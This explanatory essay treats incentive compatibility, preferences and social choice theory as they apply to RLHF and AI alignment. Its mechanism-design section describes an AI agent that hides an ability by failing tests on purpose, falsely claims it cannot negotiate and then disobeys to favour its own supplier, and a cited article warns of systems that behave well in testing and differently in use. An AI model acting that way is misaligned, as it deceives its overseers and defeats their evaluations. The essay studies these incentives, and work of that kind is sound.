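"Truthful" has a different meaning in the theorem and in the experiments. In the theorem, a participant is truthful if it reports the answer it has arrived at. In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues measured how often answers matched an answer key. The two can come apart when a model is mistaken, for instance about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra:

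| The model believes | The model answers | Honest report | True statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | Yes |

When researchers tell a capable model to deceive, they mostly produce cases from the first two rows, where honesty and truth go together. Testing whether peer prediction makes models more accurate also requires cases from the last two rows. If most of the models wrongly believe that Australia's capital is Sydney, then "Sydney" is the answer that best predicts the others' answers, and peer prediction would reward it.

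Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that deception is easier to detect in scientific subjects because beliefs differ less there. Shared mistakes could also help explain the weak results elsewhere.

Only the first meaning applies when an evaluator reports a taste for short answers. The report can be honest or dishonest, but there is no fact about the right length to compare it with.

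### Agents that act as well as report

An AI agent may say what it can do and then do something else. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models an agent whose preferences and abilities the designer does not know. The agent's type consists of the actions it can take, its payoff from each, its beliefs about the state of the world, and how well it can observe that state.

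In the model, an agent of type t can pretend to be type t̂ only if it can pass every test that t̂ can pass. An agent can therefore hide an ability, such as writing code, by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake one, because it couldn't pass the test. Bidders in an auction, by contrast, can report any value they like.

The agent first reports a type. The mechanism then recommends a plan, which specifies an action for each thing the agent might observe. The agent makes its observation in private and acts. It receives its own payoff u plus a reward r, which can depend on its report, its action and the state of the world ω. A reward of minus infinity stands for a ban. The mechanism is incentive compatible if, for every type t, every type t̂ that t can claim to be, and every way of acting afterwards,

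E[u(a, ω) + r(t, a, ω)] ≥ E[u(d, ω) + r(t̂, d, ω)]

Here u is the true type's payoff, a is the action the mechanism recommends after an honest report, and d is whatever the agent does after claiming to be t̂. The condition requires that the agent do best by being both honest and obedient.

It isn't enough to check the two separately. Suppose a kitchen shop lets an AI agent restock its grinders. The agent gets a payoff of 4 from ordering out of a catalogue, 5 from negotiating with the shop's usual supplier, and 8 from negotiating with a supplier that it favours. If the agent says it can negotiate, the shop tells it to deal with the usual supplier and subtracts 4 if it goes to the favoured one. If it says it can't negotiate, the shop tells it to use the catalogue, and sets no penalty for something it supposedly can't do. An agent that can negotiate then gets:

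| | Obeys | Goes to the favoured supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports honestly | 5 | 4 |
| Claims it can't negotiate | 4 | 8 |

The agent loses 1 by lying and then obeying, or by being honest and then disobeying, but it gains 3 by lying and then disobeying. Bergemann and colleagues call this a *double deviation*. The shop can prevent it by banning negotiation for any agent that claims to be unable to negotiate. The shop loses nothing from the ban, because an agent that makes this claim honestly couldn't have negotiated anyway.

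### The revelation principle with obedience

Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for such agents. If a mechanism has one round of messages before the agent acts, then whatever form the messages take, each of its equilibria has the same result as a mechanism in which the agent reports its type, receives a recommendation, and does best by reporting honestly and obeying the recommendation.

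The proof extends the argument about the halving auction. In the new mechanism, the agent only reports its type. The mechanism works out which message that type would have sent in the old one, draws the reply that message would have received, and recommends what that type would then have done. The rewards are the same as before. Suppose an agent could gain by pretending to be type t̂ and then disobeying the recommendation. It could have made the same gain in the old mechanism by sending t̂'s message and then acting in the same way, so its old strategy wouldn't have been an equilibrium.

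This last step requires that any agent who can pass as t̂ can also send every message available to t̂. Bergemann and colleagues assume this, and the assumption is reasonable if the messages are things like test results, which an agent can withhold but not forge.

The revelation principle doesn't make every desirable behaviour possible. Suppose the shop's agent learns whether demand will be high or low. The shop wants a large order if demand is high and a small one if it is low, but the agent gains 2 whenever the order is wrong. The shop can add a reward R for large orders. The agent will place a large order when demand is high only if R is at least 2, and a small one when demand is low only if R is at most −2, so no value of R works. Bergemann and colleagues state the general condition. If rewards depend only on actions, the agent's own total payoff from the desired actions must be at least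 as high as if the same actions were reshuffled among its possible observations. The shop could avoid this problem by waiting to see actual demand and basing the reward on that too.

The guarantee has other limits. Honesty and obedience form an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. The designer also needs to know every action that some agent might be able to take, though not which ones this particular agent can take, so a chemical that the landowner with the weedy lake has never heard of would still be outside the model.

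Bergemann and colleagues count as the agent's "report" any behaviour before deployment that the designer reacts to, such as a statement or a test score. They also argue that a model can misreport without understanding the situation. If developers retrain or remove the models they catch misbehaving, the ones that misbehave undetected remain.

### Applying the phrase to society

*Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes incentive compatibility as a way to keep AI systems in agreement with human society. The paper's first version, *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, explains that the term means participants need only pursue their true interests to reach optimal outcomes.

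Incentive compatibility is a different property from producing a good outcome. In the auction where the winner pays her own bid, Anna and Ben both pursue their own interests, and the painting goes to Anna, who values it more. But that auction isn't incentive compatible, because both of them bid half of what the painting is worth to them. Conversely, a developer who ignores the evaluators and makes every answer 100 paragraphs long has a strategyproof mechanism, since nobody can gain by lying, but the outcome is terrible.

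Zhang and colleagues illustrate their idea with two AI agents that each want as much of a cake as possible, while the user wants them to share it equally. If one agent cuts the cake and the other chooses first, the cutter does best to make the pieces equal. This works, but neither agent has anything to be honest about, because everybody already knows what both want and neither reports anything.

The rule no longer guarantees honesty once the agents' tastes differ. Suppose half of the cake is chocolate and half is plain. The cutter likes both equally and knows that the other agent cares only about chocolate. The cutter can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The other agent takes the piece with more chocolate, and the cutter gets nearly three-quarters of the cake. If the cutter had acted only on its own tastes, it would have cut two equal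 pieces and received half.

*On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2021) proves that this problem has no general solution. Even with two agents, no deterministic mechanism can make honesty the best policy and also guarantee each agent at least half of the cake by its own measure. Cutting and choosing meets only a weaker condition, which applies to cautious agents who don't know each other's tastes. *Equivalence of Models of Cake-Cutting Protocols* (2021) reports a harsher result by Brânzei and Miltersen for the standard model, in which a referee asks the agents questions about their tastes. Any strategyproof procedure for two agents in this model gives the whole cake to the same agent every time, which is the outcome Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

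Their mathematics is stricter than their summary. They treat an agent's reward function as its type, and require that the agent can't do better if the mechanism computes the agent's policy from a different reward function. This is a proper honesty condition, at least if the agent knows its reward function and can report it. Zhang and colleagues also use "incentive compatibility" when discussing contracts, where its standard meaning doesn't involve honesty. There, the constraint is that the weed contractor earns at least as much by working as by idling, which corresponds to the obedience half of Bergemann and colleagues' condition.

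Zhang and colleagues also describe incentive compatibility as a "free lunch", because of the revelation principle. If people are self-interested, the designer loses nothing by considering only honest mechanisms, but may still do much worse than if people would be honest anyway. Strategyproofness required the ten evaluators to give up a compromise worth 0.99 for an average of 0.1, and the revelation principle doesn't give them a way to avoid that loss.

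An article from United Nations University does use "incentive compatibility" to mean that honesty is always the best approach. That is true of strategyproof mechanisms but not of Bayesian ones. The article warns that a learning system may behave well in testing and then adopt unforeseen strategies in use. In a strategyproof auction whose assumptions hold, such a system couldn't find a bid that beats an honest one, but training could still leave it with a habit of bidding dishonestly.

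## What a preference is

A strategyproof mechanism gives people no reason to misreport their preferences. To use the honest reports, a designer also has to know what kind of preference they describe. Economists and AI researchers use the word "preference" for at least four things. Suppose Nadia often stays up late watching television, and asks a chatbot whether to watch one more episode.

- In economic theory, a preference is a ranking of outcomes, normally complete and transitive. Nadia ranks going to bed at eleven above watching another episode.
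- A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from choices. Nadia watches the extra episode on most nights, so she appears to rank it above going to bed.
- In RLHF, a preference is an annotator's click. A stranger reads two replies to Nadia's question and picks the more helpful one.
- Alignment researchers also use "preferences" for the values an AI system should serve. Nadia's may include her health, her enjoyment and her freedom to decide for herself.

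Suppose someone chooses to stay up watching something, although she ranks going to bed higher. A chatbot that copied her choices would tell her to keep watching, and one that followed her ranking would tell her to go to bed. An annotator might instead pick a reply that asks her when she has to get up.

### Rankings and choices

A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, the person either ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if she ranks x above z whenever she ranks x above y and y above z. If a ranking is complete and transitive and the list of outcomes is finite, an economist can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that higher-ranked outcomes get higher numbers. Only the order matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1. The gaps between utilities become meaningful if the person also ranks gambles consistently.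 If Nadia is indifferent between a film and a coin toss that decides between a concert and a night at home, the film's utility is halfway between the other two.

Completeness is a strong assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to move, but it may well not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a "preferential gap". A utility function can't represent it, because either two numbers are equal or one is larger.

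The economist Paul Samuelson began the study of revealed preference in 1938. He wanted to rid economics of utility, which most economists thought nobody could measure, and to work from observable choices alone (Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*).

Some choices don't fit any ranking. Suppose coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and a shopper buys four coffees and one tea for 9. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys one coffee and four teas, again for 9. Each time she could have bought the other basket for 6 and had 3 left over. Unless her tastes changed, no ranking in which more is better explains both purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases contains no conflict of this kind, either between two purchases or across a longer chain of them, some utility function fits the whole list.

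### Seventy labels out of a hundred

Suppose a developer has 100 labels comparing two replies to the same question, and 70 of them favour reply A. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. As in the earlier example with 73 choices, quite different situations would produce the same number:

- One person gave all the labels. She sees little difference between the replies and picks A seven times in ten.
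- A hundred people gave one label each. Seventy of them would pick A every time, and the other thirty would pick B every time.
- Reply A is clearly better, but 60 of the labels came from people who clicked without reading. Half of those clicks landed on A by chance, which makes 70 together with the 40 careful labels.

The developer should act differently in each case:

| Decision | One person wavers | People disagree | Labels are careless |
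| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which reply should users get? | A, though B is nearly as good | Whichever each user wants | A |
| Should the chatbot ask users what they want? | Hardly worth the trouble | Yes | No |
| What if B is much cheaper to produce? | Use B | Use B for the people who want it | Probably still use A |
| How can the developer improve the data? | There is little to gain | Record who wants which reply | Pay for careful reading |

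If 70% of labels favor answer A and 30% favor B because people disagree, a chatbot that always gives A suits 70% of people. One that matches that split, giving A 70% of the time and B 30%, suits only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% on average. Asking each person first could suit everyone.

Standard training does none of these. With the same penalty for differing from the original model as in the "I don't know" example, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.85/0.2). A model that initially gave the two replies equally often then gives A about 98.6% of the time. This is good if the labelers were careless, and harmless if one person was wavering. But if people disagree, almost 30% of users keep getting the reply they didn't want.

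The careless case also shows that 0.85 may not be the size of anybody's preference. Many researchers use a more general formula than Bradley–Terry, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(βU). U is the choice's expected utility, and β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer, from zero (at random) to infinity (always). The 70 labels determine only β times the gap in utility. With β = 1 the gap is 0.85, and with β = 0.1 it is 8.5. The labels fit equally well if the annotators prefer B by 0.85 but tend to pick the reply they like less (β = −1). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations can't rule out explanations like this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people err because their time and attention are limited, which gives more weight to choices people have thought about for longer.

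The developer can learn more by repeating the question a week later. Someone who wavers gives the same answer twice with probability 0.58, while people who firmly disagree with one another all repeat their answers. If the same people click without reading both times, 70% of answers match. But if everyone is careless 60% of the time, 58% of answers match, just as with wavering, and the developer would have to pay for more careful reading to tell the two apart.

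Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. In a simulation by Rawat, a worker compares careers that differ in pay and in amenities such as the commute. A reward model that treated all jobs as equally pleasant led to decisions worth 91% of the best possible value, and stayed at that level with up to 5,000 comparisons. A model with the right variables reached 99.9% with 25. Similarly, a reward model with no information about who is asking can't learn that 30% of users want reply B.

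### What an annotator judges

A click also differs from a purchase because the annotator doesn't bear the consequences of her choice. She answers a question the developer wrote, such as how well each reply follows the user's instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call her answer a judgment of "goodness-of-a-kind". For example, someone who dislikes poetry can still say which of two sonnets is the better sonnet.

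The wording of the question can therefore change the labels even when what people want stays the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. The same people might answer differently if asked whether such a chatbot would be good overall, taking the law and the writers into account. Combining the answers to the first question, under any voting rule, doesn't give the group's view on the second.

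Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think researchers misdescribe RLHF when they say it aligns a model with human preferences. In their view, it in practice teaches the model an approximation of standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and annotators' choices are evidence about how those standards apply. This seems right about annotators who follow their instructions. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer because she likes long answers is expressing her own preference, and the reward model is trained on both kinds of choices without distinguishing them.

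### Preferences as the target of alignment

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mainly argues against what it calls the "preferentist" approach, in which an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible. It argues in part that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. For example, two people might choose lentil soup over beef stew, one out of concern for animals and the other to avoid salt. If they then choose between a salty vegetable pie and unsalted chicken, the first will probably want the pie and the second the chicken. A system that has only their ranking of soup and stew can't predict this difference, even if it fits a utility function to that ranking.

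Preferences also change. When a person's preferences change because she learns something, a system can try to serve the preferences she would have if she were well informed. But people's preferences also change when they adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, which doesn't make them better informed. A system that serves Nadia's current preference for another episode may also strengthen it, much as the click-seeking website changed its users' opinions. Someone would have to decide which influences are legitimate, and her preferences can't settle that because the influences change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that economists, political scientists and decision theorists already have formal models of layered and changing preferences that alignment researchers could adapt.

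Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another and can say how. For a general assistant, they propose aligning it with the standards of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences. It would admit that some options are hard to compare, help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best, and refuse to harm others. It would still need to learn what each user prefers, but as information for doing the job well.

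Their proposal matters most in cases like Nadia's, where her choices and her considered views conflict. But it leaves open what a good assistant would tell her. People disagree about that, and a developer who trains on their judgments is again collecting labels, 70% of which may favour one reply.

Researchers rarely explain which view of values they hold. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and report that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% let preferences stand in for values, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. These figures probably don't represent the whole field, because Smart and colleagues searched among papers that cite four well-known works on learning from human feedback and so were likely to find papers about preferences. Their readers also disagreed fairly often. The text reports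 average agreement of around 85%, but the figures in the table average about 70%. Agreement was only 51% on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing. The finding about preferences is one of the firmer ones, with 85.5% agreement.

### What revealed preference was for

Smart and colleagues blame economics for part of this. They trace the use of preferences in RLHF to revealed preference theory, which they describe as the view that an observer can infer an agent's values or goals from its behaviour.

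Economists can fairly reply that revealed preference was never a theory of value. On the strictest reading, "Nadia prefers another episode to bed" just means that she chooses the episode when both are available. Beck rejects this reading but describes it fairly. An economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean, in the everyday sense, that she values it more. In her work, she uses "preference" as a technical term for a summary of choices that helps her predict other choices. A streaming company could use Nadia's revealed preference to forecast how much she will watch, but that wouldn't show that watching is good for her or that she thinks it is.

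The reply defends Samuelson, but it doesn't defend a developer who trains a system to maximise such a summary. The developer also has to assume that people are better off when they get what they choose. Some economists assume this when they measure welfare, but it isn't part of the theory of revealed preference.

When a task requires only prediction, people's choices can be very useful. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) studies people who delegate choices between risky options to an AI agent. Some describe their attitude to risk badly, so the agent decides badly for them. Information about their own choices can reduce this problem.

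Philosophers still disagree about whether economists can do without mental states even for prediction. Beck takes an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it to be avocado. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict her next meal wrongly, and so needs to know what she believed. Beck also argues that a preference can't explain a choice if it is nothing more than the choice. Dietrich and List go further and argue that preferences are real but, like electrons, can't be observed directly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists have to describe the options as the agent sees them, so that Sam chose what she took to be avocado. But she argues that they can still treat the preference itself as a pattern of behaviour.

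Even that concession affects RLHF. Suppose an annotator picks reply A because she believes a false statement in it. On Thoma's account, she chose the reply she took to be correct. The dataset records only that she chose reply A. A reward model trained on many such labels will learn to favour statements annotators believe, whether or not they are true.

### What it means for an AI system to have preferences

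Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings of "AI preferences". In the literal reading, an AI system's preferences are its rewards. They see a problem with this, because a modern model is trained first to predict text and then on a complicated mixture of other rewards, and it is hard to know what it ends up pursuing. Alex Turner raises a more basic objection, that trained agents needn't want reward at all.

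On the other reading, a preference is just shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are consistent enough, an observer can describe the system as if it were maximising a utility function, whatever is happening inside it. Bergemann and colleagues place this reading in the revealed preference tradition, and expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent. They add that the preferences will usually depend on the system's instructions, since a model told to make a million dollars will choose differently from one told to summarise a report.

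Researchers can test the "as if" reading without settling whether a model wants anything, because they only have to check whether the model's choices are consistent.

### Twenty models choose their tasks

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, ran such tests on 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. Many earlier researchers had only asked models what they would prefer. In these experiments, the model names its choice on the first line and then has to do the task. There were three kinds of choice:

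- a shorter or longer version of the same task, which was either tedious (such as putting words in alphabetical order) or creative (such as inventing metaphors);
- one of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora;
- one of two professional tasks from GDPval, a collection of work from 44 occupations.

For the professional tasks, Wang and colleagues saved money by cutting the model off after 300 tokens (short pieces of text), but they hadn't told it about this limit when it chose.

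Wang and colleagues scored the questions and professional tasks with the Bradley–Terry model and report the scores on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, an option that scores about 147 points higher than another is chosen over it 70% of the time. Questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking scored 310 points lower, other things equal, so a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. The most popular questions were ones the researchers had constructed to match what models write when they can write about anything, which is mostly contemplative essays, often about memory or attention.

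Models were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a task if the task was tedious, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues call it tedium aversion. Avoiding mistakes may explain part of it. The tedious tasks have right and wrong answers, so a model that chose only to minimize mistakes would also sort 80 words instead of 160. That wouldn't explain why, among models that reason before answering, the more capable ones tended to choose longer creative tasks.

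To measure consistency, Wang and colleagues counted cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Someone choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles (correlation −0.67).

Part of this trend comes from models that favour an option because of its position. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order, so a model that always picks the first one will produce as many cycles as a model that chooses by coin flip. When they left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for the Quora questions fell to −0.60. For the professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with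 13 models. They prefer the full results because they consider a model with cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is a reasonable way to measure coherence, but it means the trend may partly show that better models read both options before choosing, which is less interesting than a trend towards settled preferences.

Thoma's point about describing options applies here too. Llama's choices are almost perfectly consistent if "the task that came first" counts as a feature of an option. An observer has to decide which features count before testing for coherence, because any set of choices will pass if the options are described finely enough.

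Wang and colleagues also compare their design to the incentive-compatible experiments of behavioural economists. In such an experiment, a person who wants a mug but says she prefers a pen goes home with the pen. She has a reason to be honest because she cares what she takes home. A model that has to do the task it chooses has the same reason only if it cares which task it does. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose, and take no position on whether models experience anything. The model's choices are enough to show a preference in that sense, but they don't show that the mechanism gave the model an incentive to be honest.

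Rawat recommends treating tests like these as diagnostics of a particular system, because the results of earlier ones varied with the prompt, the model and the subject. The tests aren't evidence of the kind of stable utility function that economists use to judge welfare.

A mechanism designer also needs the agent to respond when the terms change, and consistent choices between tasks don't guarantee this. A model can consistently choose to write about memory rather than real estate and still not work any harder for the chance to do so. Wang and colleagues suggest that model preferences could one day be a basis for trade between people and AI systems, but they also cite an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences to improve their work and found no reliable effect.

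## Applying voting theorems to human feedback

A developer who trains a chatbot on 70 labels preferring one reply and 30 preferring another is combining people's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* makes the general claim that every method of training on preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. Social choice theorists have proved many theorems about such rules, but before applying one to RLHF, a reader has to check what the voters submit and what the rule outputs. If the theorem involves independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the reader also has to check which of the several conditions with that name it uses.

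### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a chatbot has to name a colour, and evaluators rank blue (B), red (R) and green (G). Sixty per cent of them rank the colours B, R, G, and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. The developer wants a rule that turns individual rankings into one ranking for the group. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked for a rule that meets five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
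- *Transitivity*: the result is a ranking, so it can't run in a circle.
- *Pareto*: if everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
- *IIA*: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- *No dictator*: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options.

Ranking options by majority comparisons can produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's example. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option below it on each ballot, fails independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose 40% of people rank three colours R, G, B and 60% rank them B, R, G. R gets 0.7 of the maximum possible points, B gets 0.6 and G gets 0.2, so R comes first. If the 40% then decide that green is the worst colour and switch to R, B, G, B rises to 0.8 while R stays at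 0.7. B now comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about blue and red.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick only a winner, so a developer can't avoid the problem by asking for a winner instead of a ranking. But both theorems are about rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and many combinations cause no problem. In the colour example, majorities prefer B to R, R to G and B to G, which gives the ranking B, R, G. Majority preferences also never form a cycle when evaluators disagree only about length, as in the earlier example with the median.

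### Ballots and labels

Dai and Fleisig compare the usual setting of social choice theory with RLHF:

| | Election | RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Endless possible answers, of which evaluators see a sample |
| What people hand in | Often a full ranking from every voter | Comparisons of a few pairs, from evaluators who may not represent the users |
| Result | One winner, or a few | A score for any answer, including new ones |
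| How researchers judge it | Conditions like Arrow's, or the utility lost | Mostly accuracy on new answers |

Some of Arrow's conditions are easy to meet with human feedback. A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking is always transitive, and a developer who pools labels from many people is unlikely to create a dictator. The counterpart of the Pareto condition is more demanding. Dai and Fleisig restate it for answers and evaluators that may not be in the data: if everyone in the population values answer a above answer b by more than some margin, a's score must exceed b's by more than that margin. No dataset shows such agreement directly, so the developer has to assume something about how people's tastes depend on the features of an answer.

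A condition from voting theory can also change its meaning when it is applied to human feedback. In an election, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote is a *Condorcet winner*, and a Condorcet-consistent rule elects it whenever one exists. Dai and Fleisig's version for reward models compares average rewards instead. Suppose 60 of 100 people value a one point above b, and the other 40 value b three points above a. A majority prefers a, but b's average is 0.6 points higher, so the two versions of Condorcet consistency require opposite rankings.

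Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to RLHF, because nobody submits the rankings it takes as input. It does apply to an idealised version with a finite list of answers, in which every evaluator has a ranking and the labels cover all pairs. Even for that version, Dai and Fleisig warn against naively concluding that AI systems can't be built on direct input from the public. Which of the theorem's conditions matter depends on the decision, and a developer may not need the one that fails.

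### Mishra's two impossibility theorems

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is "no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI systems universally through RLHF by democratic means. The argument assumes that every evaluator ranks every conversation in a set. Even with that assumption, the conclusion differs from what Arrow proved, which is that no rule meets all five conditions. Several rules are usually acceptable once the developer gives up one condition, but that is a separate claim from the theorem.

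Mishra's practical proposal, that developers should disclose the voting rule they use, depends only on the fact that different rules can produce different winners. Mishra illustrates this with three options, which 30% of evaluators rank x, y, z, 45% rank y, z, x, and 25% rank z, x, y. According to Mishra, plurality (most first places) selects x and majority rule selects y. But y has the most first places, and majority rule selects no winner, since 55% prefer x to y, 75% prefer y to z, and 70% prefer z to x. Mishra may have swapped the two results, because a ranked-choice runoff would eliminate z, transfer its votes to x, and elect x with 55%. The proposal still holds, because plurality and the runoff produce different winners.

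The other theorem, by Amartya Sen, shows that a rule can't accept every combination of preferences, respect the Pareto condition, and also let at least two people each decide a matter that is private to them. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the classic example of two people, Prude and Lewd, and a controversial book. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and least wants nobody to read it. If each decides about their own reading, "nobody" beats "Prude", and "Lewd" beats "nobody". But both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so under the Pareto condition "Prude" beats "Lewd", and the group's preferences run in a circle.

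Mishra adapts this example to three chatbot outputs about a political party, but changes one of the rankings, which removes the conflict. Evaluator A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and evaluator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B decide both disputed pairs, which selects output 2. This satisfies the Pareto condition because output 2 is B's favourite, so no other output is better for both evaluators.

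Sen's theorem is sound, but it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that any system trained with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". The theorem shows that some combinations of preferences cause trouble, and in the example this happens because Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads. If users care only about their own conversations, a chatbot that adapts to each of them can respect everyone's private wishes. But people do care about some of what a chatbot tells others, such as how to build a bomb. Sen's theorem matters for rules about that kind of content, and much less for whether a particular user gets short answers.

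### Why a reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does

The idealised version of RLHF fails Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitted Bradley–Terry scores put answers in the same order as the Borda count, which violates this condition.

The reason is short. Let p(a, b) be the share of labels that favour a over b. At the best fit, a small change in any one score r can't make the labels more probable, which works out to the following condition for each answer a:

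sum over b of p(a, b) = sum over b of e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The left side is a's actual number of wins against all the other answers, and the right side is the number the model predicts. The model has to match each answer's total, but not the result for any single pair. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted total, because every answer is compared against the same set of answers. So ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which is the Borda order.

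For the colours, the best fit gives R a score of 0.31, B a score of 0 and G a score of −1.24:

| Pair | Share of labels | Model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B over R | 60% | 42% |
| R over G | 100% | 82% |
| B over G | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the predicted and actual totals agree. Red's actual wins are 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and its predicted wins are 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.4. Red's large margin over green raises its score above blue's, although most evaluators prefer blue to red.

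The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score. Changing how the pairs are drawn can change the winner, even if every evaluator's opinions stay the same. Stanford describes a version in which the pairs come from the language model itself, so an answer's rank depends on how often it beats the answers the model typically writes. Suppose the model names green 10% of the time and blue and red 45% each. If we count a colour drawn against itself as half a win, blue now wins 55.5% of the time and red 50.5%, so blue gets the higher score. This happens whenever green makes up less than a fifth of the model's answers. Stanford also warns that developers may oversample some kinds of answers, such as long or controversial ones.

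Whether RLHF follows majorities also depends on the number of labels per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. This is compatible with the Borda result because, with one label per pair, an answer that wins all its comparisons has a win rate of 100% and so comes first under either rule. But one evaluator's choice may differ from that of the majority of the population.

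The same paper cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a circle among majorities approaches one as the pool of annotators grows. This result must depend on how varied the annotators' preferences are. With the 60–40 split over colours, adding more annotators would never produce a circle.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, rather than replacing the Borda count. The developer can then treat a wide range as a sign of disagreement. They tested this on data that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. The method detected the conflict, and using the ranges cautiously made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

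### When scores must be a weighted sum of features

The Borda count respects unanimity. If everyone ranks x above y, then x beats everything that y beats, and y as well, so x gets a higher score. Reward models can violate unanimity when they can't score each answer independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies *linear social choice*, in which both the evaluators' values and the fitted scores are weighted sums of an answer's features.

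In an example based on theirs, two-thirds of the evaluators like detail and warmth equally, and the other third care only about having less detail. The evaluators compare answers a, b and c, and the developer uses the fitted model to score a new answer d. Detail and warmth are measured relative to an average answer, so they can be negative.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the two-thirds | Value to the third | Fitted score |
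| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.47 |

Everyone prefers d to c, but d gets the lower score. The two groups rank a, b and c in opposite orders, and the best fit to their labels spaces the three scores evenly. A weight of 0.47 on detail and zero on warmth produces this spacing exactly, so the model's scores don't reflect anyone's preference for warmth.

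Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen even when evaluators have compared every pair. Their construction puts two answers that everyone ranks the same way so close together that the agreement hardly affects the fit. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry model and a broad family of similar methods, which all minimise a convex penalty for disagreeing with evaluators. These methods also fail *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and weighted sums can produce it. Ge and colleagues designed another rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that meets both conditions.

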